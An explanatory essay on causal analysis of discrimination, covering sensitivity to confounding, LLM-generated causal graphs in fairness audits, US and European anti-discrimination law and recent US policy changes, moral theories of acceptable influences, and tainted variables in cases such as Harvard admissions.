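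The data also limit the size of the direct effect, but only loosely. By the formula that Bhadane and colleagues use, being a woman could have changed the chance of admission to department A by anything from −84 to +80 percentage points. These limits allow for any confounder, even an absurd one, so they show how little the table proves by itself but don't show which explanation is likely.

### How strong would the confounder have to be?

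Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no hidden confounding with a range of assumptions about its strength. The idea goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. The analyst recalculates the effect assuming confounders of different strengths. An expert then judges whether a confounder could plausibly be strong enough to overturn the conclusion.

In the earlier linear example, W = 2A + noise and Y = A + 3W, so the direct effect was 1 and the indirect effect 6. Suppose an analyst estimated these coefficients by regression, with an unexplained variance of 1 in both W and Y. If a hidden confounder makes the noise in W and the noise in Y correlate at −0.45, the true coefficient of W is 3.5 instead of 3, which makes the indirect effect 7 and the direct effect zero. At a correlation of +0.45, the indirect effect is 5 and the direct effect is 2. The overall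 gap is 7 and the data fit equally well in every case, so the data cannot determine the correlation or whether there is any direct discrimination.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied the idea to predictors that should give a person the same result as they would have received in another racial group. One of their data sets covers American law students. The task is to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and an admission test, and race influences both inputs. Their procedure has five steps:

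1. Fit a causal model that assumes no hidden confounding, and calculate the part of each student's earlier grades and test result that the model does not explain.
2. Train a predictor on these unexplained parts alone. If the model is right, race does not influence them.
3. Fit a second model in which the unexplained parts correlate at some level p because of a hidden confounder.
4. Use the second model to calculate what each student's grades and test result would have been in another racial group.
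5. Put these altered results through the predictor from step 2, and average the squared change in its predictions.

When p is zero, the predictions do not change. For the law students, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, increased gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose quickly again. The researchers suspect that a slight error in the model caused the first jump and numerical instability caused the last. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. The researchers found a similar curve in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where the task was to predict health from three measures of satisfaction at work. Three variables have three correlations between them, so the researchers used a program to search for the combination that produced the most unfairness within a given limit.

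At every level of confounding, the predictor scored as fairer than two ordinary models, one that used race and one that left it out. But the researchers measured the ordinary models differently, which weakens the comparison. They measured how far those models' predictions were from the supposedly fair predictor's, not how much they changed when a person's race changed. An ordinary model can differ from the fair predictor just by being more accurate. The analysis also assumes that all the arrows are right and that only the independence of the unexplained parts is in doubt.

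### Graphs from data and graphs from language models

Some programs also try to learn the arrows. One family assumes faithfulness, tests which variables are independent of each other, and removes arrows accordingly. Another scores many graphs and keeps the one that scores best. More recently, researchers have asked large language models for a graph, on the theory that a model trained on vast amounts of text has learned much of what people know about causes.

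Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, checked whether such graphs preserve the path that an audit needs. They used a published graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows, and 100 simulated patient records. In that graph, sex affects cognitive test scores by a single path, sex → brain volume → test score, and the effect is clearly negative (−0.57). They estimated the same effect with each new graph and recorded whether it was negative, positive or indistinguishable from zero.

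The researchers gave the language model only the names and descriptions of the variables. They prompted it in three ways: about one pair of variables at a time, about the effects of one variable at a time, and about the whole graph. In the whole-graph method, the model produced three complete graphs, the best two were merged, and the model revised the result. The researchers ran each method five times. The table reports accuracy as the average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a graph includes more of the true arrows and fewer false ones.

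| Method | Accuracy of the arrows | Runs with the true path | Runs with no path from sex to the test score | Runs with the wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair by pair | 0.59 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Variable by variable | 0.65 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Whole graph | 0.69 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The method with the most accurate graphs reached the wrong conclusion in all five runs. In four of them, the graph had no arrow out of sex, so the estimated effect was exactly zero and an auditor would have seen no disparity to investigate. Omitting the arrow from sex to brain volume gets only one of 19 arrows wrong, but it removes the whole effect. The merged graph had an arrow out of sex in four runs, but in three of those the model deleted every such arrow at the revision step, when the researchers told it to remove weakly justified arrows.

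The pair-by-pair method made a different mistake, adding a direct arrow from sex to the test score in four runs. If an auditor had accepted brain volume as a resolving variable, that arrow would have made an acceptable influence look like unresolved discrimination.

Programs that learned from the 100 records did no better. Three of the four found no path. The fourth reached the right conclusion by accident, because it found nine paths with large effects that mostly cancelled out, and the effect along the true path had the wrong sign.

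This is one path in one simulated data set, and the language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that is far weaker than current ones. A stronger model might well keep the missing arrow. But the study shows that a graph can have a good overall accuracy score and still get the sensitive attribute's arrows wrong, so an auditor has to check those arrows separately.

### Is sex or race a cause at all?

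All these methods treat sex or race as a variable that could take another value while the rest of the graph stays in place. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejected this assumption for race in 2019 and extended the argument to sex in a 2020 paper with Lily Hu. *Uncovering Algorithmic Discrimination* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) summarises the objection and tries to answer it.

A test for discrimination usually compares two people who match in everything relevant except race. Kohler-Hausmann sees race as a social category that shapes which schools, jobs and neighbourhoods are open to people, and how others interpret their other traits. The same address or work history can therefore mean something different for a black person and a white person, so Kohler-Hausmann calls it "a mistake to talk about identical units" that differ only in race. Anyone who imagines a white person with exactly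 the same record as a given black person is assuming that race had little to do with how that record came about.

The objection holds that some of the supposed effects of race are part of what the category is. This is a stronger claim than that race has many effects, which a graph with many arrows could show. A chess bishop's diagonal move, for example, is part of what makes it a bishop, and nobody could turn it into a rook while keeping its way of moving. If being steered toward certain fields was part of what it meant to be a woman in 1973, then the arrow sex → department does not connect two separate things and cannot be isolated. It then makes little sense to ask how the committee would have treated a woman if she had applied where she would have applied as a man. The division into direct and indirect effects depends on that question, so it loses its meaning too.

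One reply is to intervene on something narrower, such as the name on an application or, as Pearl proposed, the sex entered on a form. Such an experiment varies the race or sex that the decision-maker perceives, so nobody has to imagine a different life for the applicant. Kilbertus and colleagues add that data sets often contain only an imperfect measurement of the attribute anyway.

This answers the objection for the arrow from sex to admission, but not for the one from sex to department. It also does not settle what the result means, because an employer's reaction to a name depends on what the employer associates with the group, and Kohler-Hausmann would regard those associations as part of what race is.

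Alvarez and Ruggieri prefer to keep comparing two people but let their other traits differ. In their example, a university grants tenure on the number of publications alone. It turns down Clara, a mother, and Mike, who each have 12 papers, and gives tenure to Vincent, who has 18. Clara's record matches Mike's, so the usual comparison finds no discrimination. But research on academic careers has found that parenthood holds mothers back more than comparable fathers. If that penalty is six papers, Clara would have had 18 as a man, so she should be compared with Vincent.

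To find such a comparator, one estimates what the complainant's record would have been in the other group and looks for a real person with a similar record. The choice between Mike and Vincent is another form of the disagreement over resolving variables. Comparing Clara with Mike treats publications as fully justifying the decision, while comparing her with Vincent excludes the part of the difference that arises from motherhood. Alvarez and Ruggieri argue for using the adjusted comparison in future cases about algorithms, but do not claim that it is always better.

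They accept in their reply that a person's other traits would change along with sex or race, but they still have to estimate by how much. Here, that means estimating the size of gender's effect on publications. Anyone who fully accepts Kohler-Hausmann's argument will deny that such a number exists, and those who think it exists still have to get it right. If the penalty were three papers instead of six, Clara's comparator would be a man with 15 papers, and the university might have turned him down too.

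## How law and ethics decide which influences are acceptable

Two people can agree on every arrow in a causal graph and still disagree about which paths are discriminatory. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, describe an employer who should not discriminate by political belief. Applicants' beliefs influence where they live and how much community service they do, and the employer takes both into account:

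- belief → home address → hiring
- belief → community service → hiring

Binkyte and colleagues accept the second path because community service indicates how well a candidate would suit the post. They reject the first because an employer cannot use candidates' addresses to justify a difference between them. The two paths have the same shape in the graph and could carry effects of the same size, so someone who knows the job has to say which one is permitted.

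For decades, courts and legislatures have judged which influences are acceptable. The law mostly sets out what each side has to prove when a practice disadvantages a group, and does not provide a list of acceptable variables.

### Disparate impact and disparate treatment

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can violate it in two ways. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of one of these attributes. *Disparate impact* means using, without adequate justification, a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others.

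The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company and made "business necessity" the test. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, recounts this history to argue that federal agencies took the doctrine too far.

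In a causal graph, the company's rule corresponds to the path race → education → employment. Education could not justify the racial gap in employment because the jobs did not require it, although it might justify a gap in hiring for a teaching post. A variable can therefore be resolving for one decision but not another.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

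1. *Disparity.* The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. *Business necessity.* The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. *Less discriminatory alternative.* If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

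A gap alone does not satisfy the first step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were non-white and most other employees were white. The Supreme Court held that they had to identify the specific practice responsible. Berkeley's overall gap would fail for the same reason, because it does not identify anything a particular department did. Regulators also use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. At Berkeley, the women's rate was 78% of the men's, just under four-fifths. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, warn that papers on algorithmic fairness often mistake this rule for a rigid legal threshold.

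The second step determines who has to make the argument, which is also how the sceptical and benevolent defaults differ. *Wards Cove* required the employer only to produce some evidence of a business justification and left the plaintiff to persuade the court that it was inadequate. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in 1991. Now, once the plaintiff has proved the disparity, the employer must justify the practice or lose, much like under the sceptical default. But Title VII defines neither "job related" nor "business necessity", so the parties can still dispute how good the justification has to be.

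The third step has no counterpart in the definition of a resolving variable. Suppose a job requires physical strength, and the employer's test passes 80% of men and 40% of women. A second test predicts performance equally well and passes 70% of men and 55% of women. Strength justifies a gap on either test, but an employer who refuses to switch to the second should lose the case. Labeling strength a resolving variable doesn't distinguish the two tests, because both measure strength.

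Disparate treatment law forbids using the attribute itself, even when it predicts accurately. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required female employees to pay almost 15% more into their pension fund than men, because women live longer on average. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted the statistic but still found the practice unlawful, because Title VII protects individuals and many women die earlier than the average man.

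This rule creates a problem for methods that need the sensitive attribute as an input, such as the interview model that subtracted half a point from every man. In the United States, the 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or set different pass marks by race or sex, and a court could well apply that ban to such a model.

Employers can also commit disparate treatment while trying to avoid disparate impact. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had outperformed the others and it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, because the city did not have a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost such a suit.

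### US federal policy since April 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, told agencies to give low priority to enforcing any statute or regulation to the extent that it includes disparate-impact liability. It also told them to re-examine their pending cases, as the law firm Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI* explains. The agencies have since changed their rules in several areas:

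- *Programmes that receive federal money.* Title VI of the 1964 Act forbids these to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025, and the Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June 2026. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported the same change for schools in July, and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar rule for health care.
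- *Credit.* The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, took effect on 21 July 2026. It removed the "effects test", the credit regulations' name for disparate impact, which had stood since 1977 according to the National Consumer Law Center, in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.
- *Consumer protection.* The Federal Trade Commission gave up cases based on disparate impact in August, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported.
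- *Employment.* On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The EEOC has since voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, dates to 2012. In October it was also preparing to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, and had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

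The June opinion goes furthest in changing which influences count as acceptable. It accepts disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination. It concludes that business necessity is "not a high bar" and that a practice passes if it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. It treats background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores as presumptively job-related. This is close to the benevolent default, because almost any variable between race and hiring would justify a gap until a plaintiff showed that it had no plausible connection with the job.

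The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear liability will start to balance their workforces by race. It cites New Haven as an example. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* quotes a similar complaint from the executive order, that disparate-impact doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ.

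The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose (the abstract of their essay appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). The opinion's own summary of the three steps partly supports them. The opinion accuses the EEOC of basing liability on "disparate effects alone", but under those steps an employer who proves business necessity wins unless the plaintiff can produce an alternative that works as well. The worry about incentives is harder to dismiss, since New Haven did discard its exam. But the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, so employers already face liability if they react to a disparity in that way.

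An opinion from this office guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) notes that Title VII itself has not changed and that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under it. *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026) adds that claims under state law survive. States whose laws cover disparate impact can therefore keep enforcing them. But the constitutional guarantee of equal protection also binds states, so a court that accepted the opinion's reasoning might apply it to those laws.

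The law on disparate impact differs by statute. Private plaintiffs have been unable to enforce disparate-impact regulations under Title VI since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so if an agency repeals its rule, nobody can bring the claim. In credit, borrowers can still argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers disparate impact, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's contrary reading. In housing, the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015.

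The Supreme Court will also soon decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes the case, which concerns four selective schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. A group of parents claims that the district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to admit more black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans. A court originally dismissed the case because Asian Americans were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. A causal graph would not help establish the district's motive, because it shows which criteria influence admission, not why the district chose them.

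### Objective justification in Europe

European law draws a similar distinction between *direct discrimination*, which is based on a protected characteristic, and *indirect discrimination*, which results from a rule that looks neutral. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) explains that, under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a general policy that disproportionately harms one group can be discriminatory even without intent, unless it has an "objective and reasonable" justification. To meet this standard, the policy must pursue a legitimate aim, and its means must be reasonably proportionate to that aim. EU law defines indirect discrimination similarly.

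Proportionality involves weighing the harm to the group against the benefit to the organisation. A variable that is relevant to the job could therefore still fail if it improves decisions only slightly and shuts out many members of a protected group. Because the result depends on all the circumstances of a case, an organisation may not know in advance whether its practice is lawful. The victim may not know either, because someone refused a loan through a bank's website cannot see whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women.

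In the United Kingdom, the Equality Act 2010 forbids both direct and indirect discrimination. An organisation can defend indirect discrimination by showing that it had good reasons, but it cannot defend direct discrimination this way, apart from specific exceptions, including one for age. Sargeant and Magnusson emphasise that direct discrimination is also broader than disparate treatment in the United States, because it doesn't depend on motive and it includes using a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic. For example, British courts treated the state retirement age as a stand-in for sex when it differed for men and women. Removing sex from a dataset would not protect an organisation that kept such a variable.

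British law is more permissive about using the sensitive attribute as an input. Sargeant and Magnusson find no general ban on considering it, and they think a model that uses it to improve accuracy may be lawful if nobody in a protected group is treated less favourably as a result. The corrected interview score might meet this condition, because the correction only removes an undeserved half point. But a man who lost the job by that half point could argue that the model treated him less favourably because of his sex, and there is no official guidance on how to decide such a case.

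Indirect discrimination can be justified if the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The UK Supreme Court has explained that the aim must correspond to a real need, and the means must be appropriate and necessary. Judges also ask whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a shop that sets a minimum height for its staff so that everyone can reach the high shelves. The rule excludes more women than men. Reaching the shelves may be a real need, but the shop would struggle to show that the height rule was necessary if a stepladder would do.

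The law's causal test also differs from the one Kilbertus and colleagues propose. A British claimant has to show that a rule puts a group at a disadvantage, but need not prove why it does. The company that hired only educated people, and therefore fewer believers, was free of unresolved discrimination because religion did not influence its decisions. Under British law, believers could still challenge the education requirement, and the company would have to justify it. Binkyte and colleagues hold that a correlation produced by a confounder should not count as discrimination, so their definition is narrower than the law's.

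### True differences and estimated differences

People in different groups sometimes differ in risk, ability or height. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that the law recognises such differences, while research on fairness tends to treat any difference in predictions as suspect. They think this happens because researchers fail to distinguish a true difference in risk from a model's estimate of it. A lender may be entitled to act on a true difference, but is responsible for errors in the estimate.

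To express this, they compare a person's true probability of an outcome, π, with the model's estimate, π̂. The error is ε = π̂ − π. With W for the legitimate variables, *conditional estimation parity* requires

E[ε | A = a, W = w] = E[ε | W = w]

for every group a and every value w. In other words, among people with the same legitimate characteristics, the average error must be the same for every group. Conditional statistical parity makes the same demand of the predictions themselves.

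Suppose that among loan applicants with the same income, 12% of those under 25 and 8% of older applicants would default. British law allows lenders to use age when pricing risk. The table compares four models.

| | Estimate, under 25 | Estimate, 25 and over | Equal predictions | Equal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12% | 8% | no | yes |
| Model 2 | 10% | 10% | yes | no |
| Model 3 | 16% | 8% | no | no |
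| Model 4 | 14% | 10% | no | yes |

Model 1 predicts the risk of both groups correctly but fails conditional statistical parity. Model 2 satisfies it by overestimating the risk of older applicants, who would be charged for defaults they do not cause. Sargeant and Magnusson warn that equalising predictions in this way can harm a protected group and so become unlawful discrimination itself. Model 3 exaggerates a real difference, and the 4 extra points it gives young applicants would expose the lender to liability. When the groups have the same true risk at every value of W, the two criteria are identical.

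The new criterion is limited, since Model 4 passes it despite overestimating everyone's risk by 2 points. The criterion is also hard to check because nobody observes an individual's true probability of default. A group's average error is easier to find, because it equals the group's average prediction minus its actual default rate, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

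Sargeant and Magnusson also use true risk to decide which variables are legitimate. A variable is not legitimate if a perfect model would not use it. Hair length correlates with sex but has no bearing on whether someone repays a loan, so a perfect model of default would not include it. A postal code may correlate with race, but a home insurer needs it to estimate the risk of flooding.

This test does not fully describe the law, which sometimes forbids people to act on a true difference. Until 2012, European insurers could charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data. The European Court of Justice ended the practice even though the data did show a difference in risk. In the shop example, the rule needs a justification because men and women differ in height. A true difference can support an organisation's defence, but how the organisation acts on that difference also matters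 legally.

### Asking a regulator to allow a variable

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, propose a procedure for applying business necessity to individual variables. They imagine a regulator who certifies a bank's lending model and decides which inputs are *allowed variables*, their name for resolving variables. They say there are necessary conditions that such a variable must meet, and they take these from disparate-impact law without spelling out a separate list. The procedure has four main requirements:

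1. The bank discloses what data it collects, which inputs its model uses and how it computes them.
2. For each variable it wants allowed, the bank shows business necessity and supports the case with data. It might show, for example, that without salary its decisions would be so bad that it would stop lending.
3. The other inputs must reveal nothing about the sensitive attribute beyond what the allowed variables already reveal.
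4. With the allowed variables fixed, changing an applicant's sensitive attribute must never change the decision. This has to hold for every applicant, and an average across applicants is not enough.

For the third requirement, let W be the allowed inputs and D the others. The regulator chooses a tolerance ε and checks, wherever there are enough applicants, that

|P(A = a | W = w) − P(A = a | D = d, W = w)| / sd(A) < ε,

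where sd(A) is the standard deviation of the sensitive attribute. The check has to cover combinations of inputs. Suppose men and women are equally likely to own a pet, but pet ownership correlates with salary among men only. Owning a pet then says nothing about a person's sex by itself, but it does in combination with salary.

The first requirement matters because a bank could hide a forbidden variable inside an allowed one. Suppose the bank is allowed to use salary and convert it into a standard currency. During the conversion, it changes the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women, so that 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The model's decisions can then depend entirely on sex, even though it appears to use only salary.

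Allowing a variable can also turn a fair system into an unfair one. In a simplified version of Chockler and Halpern's example, a bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. All the men have high salaries and are impulsive, and all the women have low salaries and are not impulsive. The bank approves everyone, so an applicant's sex makes no difference. If the regulator now allows salary, the fourth requirement holds it fixed while sex changes. A woman who became a man but kept her low salary would be impulsive, so the bank would refuse her. The bank had been fair only because the effects of sex on salary and impulsivity offset each other, and allowing salary leaves only the effect on impulsivity.

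The regulator still has to make the hardest decision, which is which influences to allow. Chockler and Halpern borrow an example of a state government that prefers graduates of prestigious universities when it hires budget analysts, because they have done best in the past. The preference disadvantages African-American applicants. Chockler and Halpern say the government would need a strong business case to be allowed to use university rank, but do not say how strong. They expect ethicists and society at large to take part in such decisions, and they expect some cases to end up in court.

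### Three moral grounds

Three moral arguments come up repeatedly when people defend an influence as acceptable or reject it.

*Relevance to the task* is the simplest. In *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), the economist John Roemer describes a principle of non-discrimination under which people competing for a position should be judged only on attributes relevant to its duties. The test in *Griggs* is similar, as is Sargeant and Magnusson's argument about hair length. An employer can apply the principle without investigating anyone's life history, but it therefore ignores how candidates came to have or lack the relevant attributes.

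Roemer's alternative is based on *the person's own choice*. He divides the causes of an outcome into circumstances, for which people are not responsible, and effort, for which they are. He accepts only the differences due to effort. Since circumstances also affect how much effort people make, Roemer groups people with the same circumstances into types and measures each person's effort relative to others of the same type. For example, a child of poor parents who studies longer than 70% of the children of poor parents has made the same effort as a child of rich parents who studies longer than 70% of the children of rich parents, even if the second child studies for more hours.

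The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman proposed a third ground in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018). When an injustice has left people worse off, treating them worse because of that disadvantage adds to the injustice. Hellman's example is an insurer that refuses cover to victims of domestic violence because they are more likely to be hurt again. The prediction may be accurate and relevant to the insurer's business, but acting on it disadvantages the victims again because of the violence. Hellman thinks this counts against the practice, though stronger reasons can outweigh it. The insurer is not obliged to repair the original wrong.

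### A pay gap that runs through working hours

Working hours are among the most widely accepted explanations for a difference in pay, but the three grounds lead to different conclusions about them. An invented company pays everyone $20 an hour. Men work an average of 42 hours a week and women 36, so men earn an average of $840 a week and women $720. The whole $120 gap runs along the path sex → hours → pay. Suppose we could also find out why the hours differ.

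| Why women work fewer hours | Hours | Pay | Relevance | Choice | Not compounding injustice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More women prefer a shorter week | 2 | $40 | accept | accept | accept |
| Illnesses that mostly affect women | 1 | $20 | accept | reject | accept |
| Partners leave the childcare to them | 2 | $40 | accept | reject | reject |
| Managers offer overtime to men first | 1 | $20 | accept | reject | reject |
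| Acceptable gap | | | $120 | $40 | $60 |

If we apply the relevance criterion only to the pay rule, the full $120 is acceptable, because the company buys hours of work and pays the same for each. But if we apply it to every decision along the path, including the managers' decisions about overtime, the last $20 could be unacceptable, because an employee's sex is not relevant to who should work overtime.

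If choice is the standard, only the $40 that comes from a preference for a shorter week is acceptable. Many people would also accept the part due to childcare, because they think parents decide between themselves who stays at home. That would raise the acceptable amount to $80. But under Roemer's own method, if sex is a circumstance, we should compare a woman who works longer than 70% of women with a man who works longer than 70% of men. They have made the same effort, so they should earn the same. If men work six hours more than women at every such rank, none of the $120 is acceptable.

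Hellman's principle differs from a test based on choice when it comes to illness, because illness is neither chosen nor caused by unjust treatment of women. Applying the principle also requires deciding whether the division of childcare is unjust. Someone who thinks it is fair would accept $100 of the gap. If they think it is unjust, they have a reason not to let it lower women's pay, but they must weigh that reason against the claim of colleagues who worked the extra hours.

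Some of this disagreement arises because the arguments apply to different parties. Roemer was mainly concerned with what a society should do, and a government could respond to the $40 due to childcare by providing nurseries. The company might then be blameless for this part of the gap, even though it is unjust. But the company causes the $20 due to overtime, and can correct it by changing how managers offer the work.

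Relevance is harder to show if the company pays a higher hourly rate to people who work more than 40 hours a week. It then has to show that their hours are worth more, perhaps because clients want to deal with one person throughout the week. In a disparate-impact case, a plaintiff could answer that the company has a less discriminatory alternative, because two employees sharing a client would serve the client equally well.

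An analyst who labels hours as a resolving variable accepts the whole $120; otherwise, under the sceptical default, the analyst rejects all of it. To accept only $40 or $60, the analyst would need a graph that shows each of the four reasons as a separate mediator between sex and hours. The analyst would also need data on all four reasons, which a company's pay records are unlikely to contain.

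## When a variable used as justification is itself biased

Employers often have some control over the variable that is supposed to justify a pay gap. Suppose a firm employs 100 men and 100 women who are equally qualified. It promotes 60 of the men and 40 of the women, and pays $100,000 a year for senior posts and $60,000 for junior ones.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Senior, paid 100 | 60 | 40 |
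| Junior, paid 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Average pay | 84 | 76 |

Men earn 8 more on average, but colleagues of the same rank earn the same. If an analyst adds rank to a regression of pay on sex, the coefficient on sex is zero. Kitagawa's formula also attributes the whole gap to composition: (0.6 − 0.4) × 100 + (0.4 − 0.6) × 60 = 8. Rank explains the gap only because the firm promoted more men than women with the same qualifications. Rank is therefore a *tainted variable*, meaning that the firm can offer it as a justification even though discrimination produced it.

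Leaving rank out of the regression gives the right answer of 8 only if the two groups are equally qualified. Suppose instead that more of the men had the necessary experience, and that fair promotions would have gone to 55 men and 45 women. Then (0.55 − 0.45) × 40 = 4 of the 8 would be legitimate and the other 4 would be due to bias. The regression gives 0 with rank and 8 without it, so both results are wrong. To find the 4, an analyst has to study promotion as a separate decision, using qualifications that the firm did not grant.

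### Tainted variables in American courts

US courts faced this problem in the 1970s, when employers began to defend themselves with regressions. In *James v. Stockham Valves* (1977), an Alabama manufacturer compared the earnings of black and white workers with the same skill level and merit rating. The appeals court objected that the company's measure of skill depended on the job a worker held, and the company had steered black workers into the worse jobs. Supervisors, who were mostly white, gave the merit ratings, so any bias in their judgement would also bias the analysis.

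The lawyer Michael Finkelstein named the argument in a 1980 *Columbia Law Review* article on how judges had received such studies. He warned that a variable like academic rank is tainted if the employer awards it and may have discriminated in doing so.

*Bazemore v. Friday* (1986) concerned the opposite complaint, that a regression had too few variables. North Carolina's agricultural extension service had separate white and black branches until 1965 and paid the black staff less. The plaintiffs' regression showed that in 1975 black employees still earned $395 a year less than white employees with the same job title, education and length of service. The appeals court rejected this evidence because the regression did not include every measurable influence on salaries. The Supreme Court held that a missing variable normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether it is admissible,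 although some regressions may be too incomplete to admit.

After *Bazemore*, leaving a variable out of a regression is less risky for plaintiffs, because an employer can no longer defeat the regression just by naming a variable it lacks. The decision left open when a plaintiff may omit a variable because it is tainted, and later courts had to decide who must prove the taint. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York* (1989), women on the faculty at New Paltz left academic rank out of their analysis of salaries. They lost on appeal because they had not shown that the university discriminated in awarding rank.

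### The personal rating at Harvard

The best-known dispute of this kind went to trial in Boston in 2018. Students for Fair Admissions, a group that opposes racial preferences, had accused Harvard of holding Asian American applicants to a higher standard than white ones. Harvard's admissions staff gave each applicant several ratings, including a personal rating for qualities such as kindness, courage and leadership. On average, Asian American applicants had better academic ratings than white applicants but worse personal ratings.

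Peter Arcidiacono, the plaintiffs' expert economist, left the personal rating out of his main model. He argued that race influenced the rating, since Asian Americans scored lower on it than their other characteristics predicted. David Card, Harvard's expert economist, included it. The rating drew on essays, letters and interviews that the rest of the data did not capture, so leaving it out could make a real difference between applicants look like a penalty. Card also pointed out that Asian Americans scored higher than predicted on the academic and extracurricular ratings, so if an unexplained difference proved bias, those ratings would be biased in their favour.

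In Card's model, being Asian American instead of white lowered the chance of admission by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average, a statistically insignificant difference. Without the personal rating, the same model showed a statistically significant penalty of about a third of a percentage point, when Harvard admitted roughly 6% of applicants. Arcidiacono's estimates were much larger. His report described an Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission who would have had a 35% chance as a white man with the same record. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (2022), by Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, estimated that Asian Americans would have been admitted at a 19% higher rate without the penalty, and that including the personal rating removed less than half of the penalty. The rating was only one reason the economists disagreed. Arcidiacono also left out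 recruited athletes, the children of alumni and some other favoured groups, whom Card included.

Judge Allison Burroughs generally preferred Card's modelling, but considered the results with and without the personal rating. She thought letters from teachers and counsellors might have described Asian Americans less favourably, and she did not rule out slight implicit bias among admissions officers. She found no intentional discrimination, and the appeals court upheld her decision in 2020.

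In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard on broader grounds, holding that its open use of race as a factor in admissions was unlawful. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life. The majority did not decide whether the personal rating was biased or whether it belonged in the regression, so a university that ignores race but still rates character could face the same dispute.

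### Controlling for too much

A variable can hide discrimination without being tainted. The power company in *Griggs* did not determine which of its workers had finished high school, but comparing only workers with the same schooling would still have hidden the effect of its diploma requirement. Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, call this *included-variable bias*, which arises when a regression controls for something that correlates with group membership but is irrelevant to the purpose of the decision. The more familiar *omitted-variable bias* arises when a regression leaves out a relevant variable. The usual remedy for omitted-variable bias, adding every available variable, makes included-variable bias worse.

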